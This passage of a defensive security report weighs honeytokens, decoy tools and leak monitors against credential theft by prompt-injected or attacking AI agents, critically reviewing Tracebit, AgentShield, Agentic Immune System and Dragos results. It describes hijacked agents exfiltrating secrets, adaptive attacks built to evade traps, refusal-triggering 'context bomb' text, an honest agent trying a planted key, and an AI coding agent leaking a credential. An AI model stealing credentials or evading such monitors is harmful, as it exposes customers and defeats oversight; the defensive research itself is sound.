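Responders revoke keys before they investigate because finding the hostile text may take hours, and a thief can use a working key far sooner. If the investigator finds no hostile text, the agent may have made a mistake, or the person talking to it may have asked for the data directly.

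The secrets within reach depend on which honeytoken fired:

| Alert | Real secrets to revoke |
|---|---|
| A fake customer token in a reply | Any in the rows that the session read |
| The same token, tried on the company's API | Any in the rows read by each session that saw it; if the logs don't show which, any in the table |
| The AWS key on the agent's machine | Every key on that machine |
| The AWS key in an old commit | Every secret in the code's history that still works |
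| A connection to the decoy server `vault` | Every credential on the machine that holds the configuration file |

Some of these secrets belong to customers. The hosting company issued 4417's API token, so it can revoke the token itself, but doing so may break the customer's website. It should send a replacement at the same time, through the customer's account page rather than through the agent.

Revoking a stolen key doesn't remove anything the thief has already created with it. Help Net Security advises checking the logs for keys, accounts and permissions added while the key was exposed. According to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), attackers in one case added their own credential to an application and then gave it the global administrator role. They would have kept their access after the company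 revoked the original secret.

### How little time there is

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (September 2026), the security researcher Bob Rudis (hrbrmstr) measured how quickly thieves use a key. He and a colleague run decoy servers on the public internet that hand out files of planted AWS keys. On 29 August, one server gave seventeen sets of keys to a machine in Tokyo, and within ten seconds the thief was trying them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took another key and tried it after ten seconds. AWS refused every Bedrock call because the keys belonged to a role that denies all access.

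Rudis compares this with a company that replaces its keys every night. If a key leaks at nine in the morning, the thief can use it for most of the day. The thieves Rudis describes ran a script against public servers, whereas a token that an agent leaks in a reply might go unread for hours, but the company can't count on that delay.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports attacks in which agents running on ARTEX searched GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in. In one of these attacks, according to Help Net Security, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for keys and passwords, five minutes after the search began. When some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help.

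Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that this was one observed case, not an average. The five minutes are counted from the start of the search, not from the leak, so the secret may have been public for a long time. If its owner had found and revoked it first, the agent could not have used it, however fast it worked.

An employee who opens an alert after 15 minutes would be too late in any of these cases. Software can respond much faster. Ghifiardi connected a decoy login page to a gateway that controls access to a mock service. When an attacking program with a valid key also logged in to the decoy, the gateway blocked it, refusing its next request at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. Another client completed all 100 of its requests. This is a single measurement on a small test system, but even a delay thirty times as long would be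 under ten seconds.

In a trial with several attacking agents at once, three of Ghifiardi's agents used a planted key 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it. If the company had noticed the key as soon as it appeared in a tool result, it would have had at least 39 seconds to act before anyone used it.

Rudis argues that a thief's haste helps the defender, since the alert comes before the thief has finished. This holds only if Amazon logs the attempt quickly. If logging takes ten minutes, even instant revocation comes five minutes too late to stop a theft like the one Microsoft describes. This possible delay is a strong argument for also checking tool results and outgoing messages, rather than relying on AWS keys alone.

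Automatic revocation can cause its own damage. If the billing system uses the same database password as the agent, revoking it stops the billing as well. In Help Net Security, GitGuardian advises companies to know which applications depend on a credential before they replace it. The hosting company can decide beforehand which secrets software may replace without approval. Software can replace the payment key by itself, because only the credential broker holds a copy. A person should approve a change to the shared database password until each system has its own password.

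An attacker who recognises a honeytoken could trigger it on purpose to make the company shut down its own service. Ghifiardi's gateway accepts an alert only if it comes from a known sensor, has a valid signature, is no more than 30 seconds old and has not been seen before. These checks stop forged alerts, but they can't stop an attacker from using the planted key to set off a real one. For that reason, and because an honest agent also triggered a honeytoken in one trial, Ghifiardi recommends narrow, reversible responses, such as cutting off one client for 15 minutes. The company needs a reliable way to tell clients apart, because blocking a shared network address would cut off everyone in the office that uses it.

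### Text that makes an attacking agent stop

When the attacker is an AI agent, a decoy can stop the attack as well as raise an alert. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes decoy secrets whose value is a short passage about a subject that a model or its provider refuses to handle, such as dangerous biology. An agent that reads the passage during an attack often stops working.

For the trial, Tracebit built an AWS account with about 300 resources and ten deliberate attack paths, and gave each agent a key with few privileges. Some runs had no decoys, and the others had one decoy secret containing the text. Across 152 runs with five models, agents completed at least one attack path in 91% of runs without the decoy and 15% of runs with it. The share of runs in which they gained full administrator control fell from 57% to 5%. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest attacker, went from 93% to zero.

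Because the comparison runs had no decoy, they don't separate the effect of the text from the effect of finding a decoy. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), Tracebit's own announcement of the trial, mentions earlier tests in which agents did less damage when their instructions warned them of possible deception. Suspicion alone may therefore account for part of the fall, though probably not most of it. Tracebit also chose the passages by trying many candidates on agents and discarding those that failed, so the passages may work less well on other models. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each condition, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%.

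Tracebit didn't test OpenAI's models or Anthropic's Fable 5. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* adds that nobody yet knows whether the method works on models stripped of their safeguards. This gap is serious because @IT reports that ARTEX can run on such models. *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. Refusals triggered by a text's subject may be harder to train away, since developers want models to refuse. However, Tracebit often strengthened its passages with ordinary prompt injection, which this training targets.

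Tracebit has a direct interest in the result. It began selling decoys with this text the same week it published the trial, and elsewhere it calls AI agents that carry out attacks an existential threat to a company like itself.

The hosting company doesn't need this method against its own hijacked support agent, because its software can stop that agent directly. The text would be more useful in an old commit or on the decoy server, where an outsider's agent might read it. But the company's own coding agent might also read the commit and stop in the middle of legitimate work. Tracebit suggests text that affects only models the company doesn't use, but this gives no protection against an attacker who uses the same model as the company.

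A larger trial, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), deals with some of these problems. It had 773 runs with seven models, and this time the comparison runs also contained ordinary decoys. Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal. It tested nine other tricks, including slow services, encrypted files that waste an agent's time, and a fake report that labelled real targets as decoys. Agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs with all nine tricks in place, and in 70 of 71 runs without them.

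Eight of those 13 successes came from OpenAI's Astra, in only ten runs, and Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive. But the tricks lengthened Astra's average run from 9 minutes to 81. No agent facing all nine tricks reached an objective within five minutes, while 41 of the 71 in the ordinary account did. Such a delay would give the hosting company time to revoke its keys even if the alert took a few minutes to arrive.

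## How well honeytokens catch exfiltration, and what they miss

Tracebit measured how much decoys slow down an attacking agent. The hosting company also needs to know what share of thefts its honeytokens would catch. Two 2026 laboratory tests give detection rates, but only for attacks that researchers wrote. A field study from the same year detected real thieves, but nobody knows how many it missed.

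### AgentShield's detection rates

AgentShield, the system that Rassul and Rashid built, checks every tool call against three kinds of trap before the tool runs:

- The three decoy tools from section 6, such as `export_all_user_data`.
- Five honeytokens: a fake API key, an administrator's password, a database connection string, an internal web address and the path to an SSH key. An alarm goes off if one of them appears in a call's arguments.
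- An allowlist of argument values, such as the bank accounts that may receive a transfer and the domains that may receive email. Any other value sets off an alarm.

Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield in AgentDojo's four simulated environments, with 128 attacks in each, or 512 runs per model. AgentShield raised an alarm in 26% to 37% of runs, depending on the model. These rates are low because the models ignored most of the attacks, and a trap has nothing to detect when the agent does nothing wrong. Rassul and Rashid report that AgentShield caught 117 of the 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 on GPT-5-mini.

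These results conflict with other numbers in the same paper. To test one of AgentDojo's built-in defences, Rassul and Rashid also measured how often attacks succeed with no defence, again over 512 runs per model. They report success rates of 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.0% for GPT-5-mini, and state that GPT-5-mini produced no successful attacks. Ten per cent of 512 is about 51 successes, not 129, and AgentShield can't have caught 125 successful attacks on a model that had none. Rassul and Rashid also give no catch rate for DeepSeek-V3, because they say its 7.2% success rate leaves too few successful attacks to judge, yet they give one for GPT-5-mini, whose success rate is lower.

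The two counts may define success differently. If the larger one includes every run in which the agent took a step the attacker wanted, it may include runs that the traps identified, which would make the catch rate partly circular. GPT-5-mini's 125 successes are close to its 127 allowlist alarms, which fits this explanation, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

The alarm counts have a similar problem. The table below compares the number of times each trap fired with its published alarm rate multiplied by 512.

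| Model | Alarm rate | Alarms in 512 runs | From decoy tools | From the allowlist | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 182 | 15 | 120 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 187 | 59 | 127 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 132 | 0 | 105 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 132 | 8 | 106 | 18 |

If two traps ever fired in the same run, even more alarms are unexplained. The honeytokens could have produced them, but they did not fire in the standard tests (section 3). They did fire in attacks aimed at credentials. If some of those attacks were among the 512 runs, the totals might fit, but the paper gives no count. It also states that only honeytokens fired on Llama 3.3, although its table lists 105 allowlist alarms for that model.

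AgentShield therefore provides very little evidence about honeytokens. The hosting company can learn from it that planted credentials sometimes catch an agent stealing credentials, but not how often.

### What the allowlist adds

Whichever totals are right, the allowlist accounted for most of the detections. Many of the attacks try to make the agent pay the attacker's bank account or email the attacker's address, and neither is on the list of approved values. These attacks can't succeed without setting off the alarm, so a high catch rate is almost guaranteed.

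An allowlist would help the support agent much less, because the agent's software already fixes the recipient of `send_reply` and no list can cover the text of a reply. The remaining defenses are the decoy tools and the honeytokens. The decoy tools raised 15 alarms on GPT-4o-mini, so they caught at most 12% of the 129 successful attacks, assuming each alarm came from a different one. The same calculation gives at most 47% on GPT-5-mini.

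An allowlist is also the trap most likely to raise false alarms. In a simulated bank, researchers can list every account that an honest user will want to pay. A real company gets new suppliers and customers every week, and a payment to any of them raises a false alarm until somebody updates the list.

Rassul and Rashid's test, which had no false alarms in 485 runs, provides little evidence of how often false alarms occur. As the previous section noted, the result is compatible with up to 79 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. Even that limit is optimistic, because the runs were AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, each run five times on GPT-4o-mini. If an agent handles a task in much the same way each time, the test is closer to 97 independent runs, and the upper limit rises to about 3.8%, or 380 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. The paper lists the same perfect score for the other three models, but according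 to a note, they have not been tested yet.

### Attackers who know about the traps

Rassul and Rashid also wrote 48 attacks for attackers who suspect or know that AgentShield is present. These attackers range from one who knows only that some defence exists to one who knows how all three traps work. They ran each attack in three languages, three times per model.

| Model | Successful attacks | Caught | Missed |
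|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 22 | 2 |

The claim that nothing evaded detection on commercial models therefore rests on 43 attacks against one old model. By the 3/*n* rule, zero misses in 43 attacks is compatible with a miss rate as high as about 7%. People wrote all the attacks by hand, and section 3 described how much better automated attackers can do.

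Agents called decoy tools 87 times across all the attacks in this test, including those without a warning about the trap. The total alone therefore doesn't support Rassul and Rashid's conclusion that warning an agent doesn't reliably keep it away. In one of the published samples, the attacker who supposedly doesn't know any details asks for a decoy tool by name, which a real attacker who had never heard of the tool wouldn't do.

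One result does favour decoy tools. GPT-5-mini made 52 of the 87 decoy calls, although no attack on it succeeded. Without the decoys, those runs would have looked like refusals, even though the agent had followed an attacker's instruction. A company could use such alarms to find hostile tickets before one succeeds.

Rassul and Rashid then used the decoy-tool alarms to train a classifier that uses 30 features of a session's behaviour, such as how many tools the agent called and whether it collected data before writing any. In a test set, it flagged 99.1% of the compromised sessions and none of the 525 harmless ones. But a session counted as compromised only if it had set off a trap. Nobody has checked whether the classifier can detect thefts that avoid the traps, which are the only ones the company would need it for. It would probably struggle with the support agent, whose harmless sessions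 and thefts look alike.

Traps have a clear advantage over filters that read incoming text because they depend much less on the attacker's language. Rassul and Rashid tried a classifier from ProtectAI that flagged 2.1% of harmless English texts but 97.5% of harmless Kurdish ones. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 flagged no harmless text but detected only about 1% of the attacks in any language. AgentShield's alarm rate on GPT-4o-mini was 45.3% for attacks in English and 34.4% for attacks in Kurdish, a far smaller difference than the ProtectAI classifier showed.

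### The Agentic Immune System

Chauhan and Revankar tested honeytokens more directly. Their Agentic Immune System places fake credentials in the model's context and searches the model's replies for them. A probe also checks the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for a pattern that appears when the model is about to use a credential. A third detector keeps a running score of how much has leaked during a conversation.

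Chauhan and Revankar used attacks from four public collections, including InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Honeytoken search alone | 30% | 0% |
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Honeytoken search and filter | 82% | 15% |
| Agentic Immune System without the probe | 71% | 0.8% |
| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
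| Full Agentic Immune System | 94% | 1.8% |

The honeytoken search raised no false alarms but flagged only 30% of the attacks. In a separate small test, it recognised 99% of honeytokens that leaked one at a time, so the replies to most of the unflagged attacks presumably contained no recognisable honeytoken. The model may have refused, encoded the token or leaked something else.

That makes the comparison with the probe uneven. The probe classifies the model's state before the model writes anything, so flagging an attack counts as a catch even if the model would have refused it anyway. A text search can flag an attack only after the model has written a honeytoken. Chauhan and Revankar don't report how many attacks produced a leak, so readers can't convert the 30% into a share of leaks caught.

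The full system raises an alarm whenever any of its detectors does, so it combines their false alarms as well as their correct detections. At its false-alarm rate of 1.8%, the hosting company in the previous section would get 180 false alarms a day. The company would also have to run its own model, because providers that sell access to a model don't expose its activations. Chauhan and Revankar warn that they tested the probe only on small models and in a controlled setting, where they knew the location of the credentials in the context.

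None of these figures applies to credentials in the arguments of a tool call, which Chauhan and Revankar left out of scope and call a "severe structural blind spot". They advise developers to apply the same checks to a call's arguments before the call runs. The support agent sends every answer through `send_reply`, so any credential it leaked to a customer would be in those arguments. AgentShield, by contrast, inspects tool calls but not the text that an agent shows directly to its user.

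### Leaks spread over many messages

An agent can also leak a secret a little at a time, so that no single message contains enough of a honeytoken to match. Chauhan and Revankar's running score is meant to catch such leaks.

After each reply, the software gives a small model, the judge, the conversation so far and 17 sets of secrets. One is the real set from the agent's context and the other 16 are substitutes. The judge estimates how likely it is that each set lies behind the reply. If the reply gives nothing away, the judge can only guess, so it assigns the real set a probability of about 1/17. If the reply contains a piece of a real secret, that probability rises. If the judge assigns the real set a probability of *q*, the reply's score is

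log₂(17*q*)

Scores are measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of possible secrets. A pure guess scores 0, a probability of one half scores about 3.1, and certainty scores about 4.1, the maximum for one reply. The software adds up the scores and blocks the reply that brings the total to a fixed limit.

The budget in the test was 10 bits. A random character from the letters and digits carries between five and six bits, so a thief who learned 10 bits would have less than two characters' worth of a 32-character token. The same budget is much too large for short secrets. A four-digit PIN carries about 13 bits, so a thief who learned 10 would have only about ten PINs left to try.

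Chauhan and Revankar tested the running score on 50 conversations they had invented, each with 20 turns and four to eight small leaks. The honeytoken search caught 6% of the conversations, and LlamaGuard, a safety filter that judges each message separately, caught 12%. The running score caught 90%, on average at the ninth turn, without blocking any harmless replies. With only 50 conversations, the Wilson interval for that 90% runs from about 79% to 96%.

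The five conversations that the score missed had most of their leaks near the beginning and ended before the total reached the budget. An attacker could also reset the total to zero by starting a new conversation. The company could prevent this by keeping one total per customer, but that total would have to decrease over time, or a customer who writes every week might reach the budget through harmless replies.

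The score tends to underestimate how much has leaked, so a total below the budget doesn't prove that the leak is small. The judge also needs the real secrets to compare them with the replies, so the company would have one more component to protect.

One result in the earlier table is hard to explain. Without the probe, the system relies on honeytokens and the running score, and it flagged 71% of attacks, while honeytokens alone flagged 30%. But each of those attacks was a single message, and one reply can add at most 4.1 bits to the score. Unless Chauhan and Revankar set a much lower budget for that test, the running score couldn't have added the other 41 percentage points.

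### Honeytokens in two million prompts

Both laboratory tests concern secrets that leak from the agent. A company's secrets can also leak from the provider that runs the model, where the company has no software to detect the leak. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a study of these leaks that HD Moore led for Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Dragos put honeytokens in two million prompts and found three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and providers that ignored Zero Data Retention settings.

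The prompts went out between July and November 2026. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, Dragos sent them through OpenRouter, an AI router. A router gives developers one account for hundreds of models and forwards each prompt to a company that runs the chosen model. That company may forward it again. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the team mapped about 2,000 routes and that hundreds of them included a system it couldn't identify.

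Each prompt contained a web address, a fake login and an AWS key that existed nowhere else. When somebody tried a key, Dragos could look up which prompt contained it, when that prompt was sent, to which model and by which route. The time between sending the prompt and the first use of the key also shows how quickly the thief acted.

A single stolen key shows which route leaked the prompt, but not which company on that route. If many stolen keys all passed through one provider but reached it through different resellers, the provider is the likely source. This inference fails if the routes also share a system that nobody can identify.

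In the most serious case, thieves took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October and tested some within hours. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the thieves then made tens of thousands of requests with the keys. Under30CEO adds that they searched for cloud storage and tried to give themselves more access. None of the three providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them. Since the providers handled Dragos's prompts alongside those of real customers, the thieves almost certainly copied customers' prompts too.

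Some of the leaks happened without a break-in. Resellers in a marketplace for model access could read and keep customers' prompts using the marketplace's ordinary logging features. Some providers in the United States passed prompts to AI organisations in China, and one planted link turned up in a Chinese company's internal chat. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that Dragos sent. Someone opened it from China 24 days later, and it was subsequently opened on several other devices.

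Programs that check links for safety also open them, but they have no obvious reason to wait three weeks, so the delay suggests that somebody had stored the prompt.

Visitors also opened links several days after Dragos had sent them in prompts marked for Zero Data Retention. Moore told Cybernews that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". A company may have a sound agreement with its router but none with the reseller that receives the prompt next.

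OpenRouter says that nobody broke into its own systems. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, it removed three providers, withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (a model as offered by one provider) until they pass a check, and adopted Dragos's method to test where providers send prompts. The magazine reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the three. ENTER.CO names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. All three companies have published accounts of how they lost or misdirected prompts, which ENTER.CO summarises:

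- At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential for a GitHub repository, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- At Phala, an attacker broke into a server that was handling requests from OpenRouter in October.
- At Novita, a configuration error sent some prompts to MiniMax, the developer of the model, between May and November.

These disclosures make the study much more credible than a security company's word alone would. If Together AI's account is right, a single credential leaked by an agent led to a second leak, which gave an outsider other companies' prompts and any secrets in them.

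The study shows that honeytokens can expose thefts that the companies holding the data had missed, but it doesn't give a detection rate. Two hundred stolen keys in two million prompts is one in 10,000, but each provider handled an unknown share of the prompts, and a thief who copied a prompt without trying its key left no trace. The study also doesn't show that every provider leaks, as Techno-Science points out.

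The hosting company could run a small version of this test by adding a fake AWS key to the support agent's instructions. It wouldn't need a new key for every request, because a different key for each provider each week would show which provider had leaked and roughly when. If the agent repeated the key to a customer, the search of outgoing messages would block it. The test is less suitable for a coding agent that can run commands, because the agent might try the key itself, as an honest agent did in one of Ghifiardi's trials.

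### Thefts that set off no alarm

A thief who takes only real data touches no honeytoken. If the tool returns whole rows, however, the thief also receives the fake token in the `legacy_api_token` column, which makes the theft detectable. Similarly, the coding assistant that NordLayer monitored read an entire configuration file in ten sessions, so a fake password in that file could have set off an alarm in the first session.

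Honeytokens can't protect data that honest users need to see. The narrow `lookup_record`, for example, returns only four billing values, and the company can't put a honeytoken among them without giving customers a false bill. Only the check against the customer's login and the daily limit on lookups protect those values.

A thief may also want the meaning of a record rather than its exact text. If the agent summarises a fake customer record, the summary probably won't include a 32-character token, but it is more likely to include an unusual name or an invented fact. Each fake record should therefore contain a few of these, and the software should search for them too. They have to be rare enough that legitimate messages never contain them.

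Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that AgentShield can't detect a theft that uses approved tools and sends the data to an approved recipient. This is the normal case for the support agent, because the thief may be the customer who opened the ticket. Searching the reply for honeytokens still works, since the search checks only the content. If the reply contains only real data, the search finds nothing and the company needs the labels from section 5.

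Some thieves never try the keys they steal, so a honeytoken among those keys raises no alert. They may want only the customer list, or they may sell the data to someone who tries the keys much later. In Dragos's study, visitors opened some links months after a single request, so alerts for honeytokens need to keep working after the honeytokens are replaced. Searching tool results and outgoing messages for honeytokens can catch a theft even if nobody tries the keys, but it can't detect a theft at the model's provider.

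An attacker who recognises a honeytoken will leave it alone, and the company will get no alert. Neither laboratory test measured how often this happens. The seven attacks that evaded AgentShield exploited gaps in its allowlist, and Chauhan and Revankar's model left out attackers who recognise honeytokens. The best defence is still to remove the real secrets, as explained in section 6.

Honeytokens also don't detect attacks that aren't thefts. A hijacked agent doesn't need to touch a fake password to refund a correct bill or delete an account.

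These gaps limit what better detectors can achieve. Suppose that a share *c* of thefts includes a honeytoken, and that the three detection points (tool results, outgoing messages and attempts to use a key) notice it with probabilities *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃. If the three work independently, the company detects this share of all thefts:

*c* × (1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)(1 − *d*₃))

With invented values of 50%, 80% and 40% for the three points, the company detects 94% of the thefts that include a honeytoken. If only 60% of thefts include one, it detects 56% of all thefts, and perfect detectors would raise that to 60%. If it places its honeytokens so that 90% of thefts include one, it detects 85% of all thefts with the same detectors.

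The company can estimate *c* from its own leak tests. It can put its usual honeytokens in place as well as the fake secret that the simulated attacker is trying to steal, then count how many successful thefts also took at least one honeytoken.
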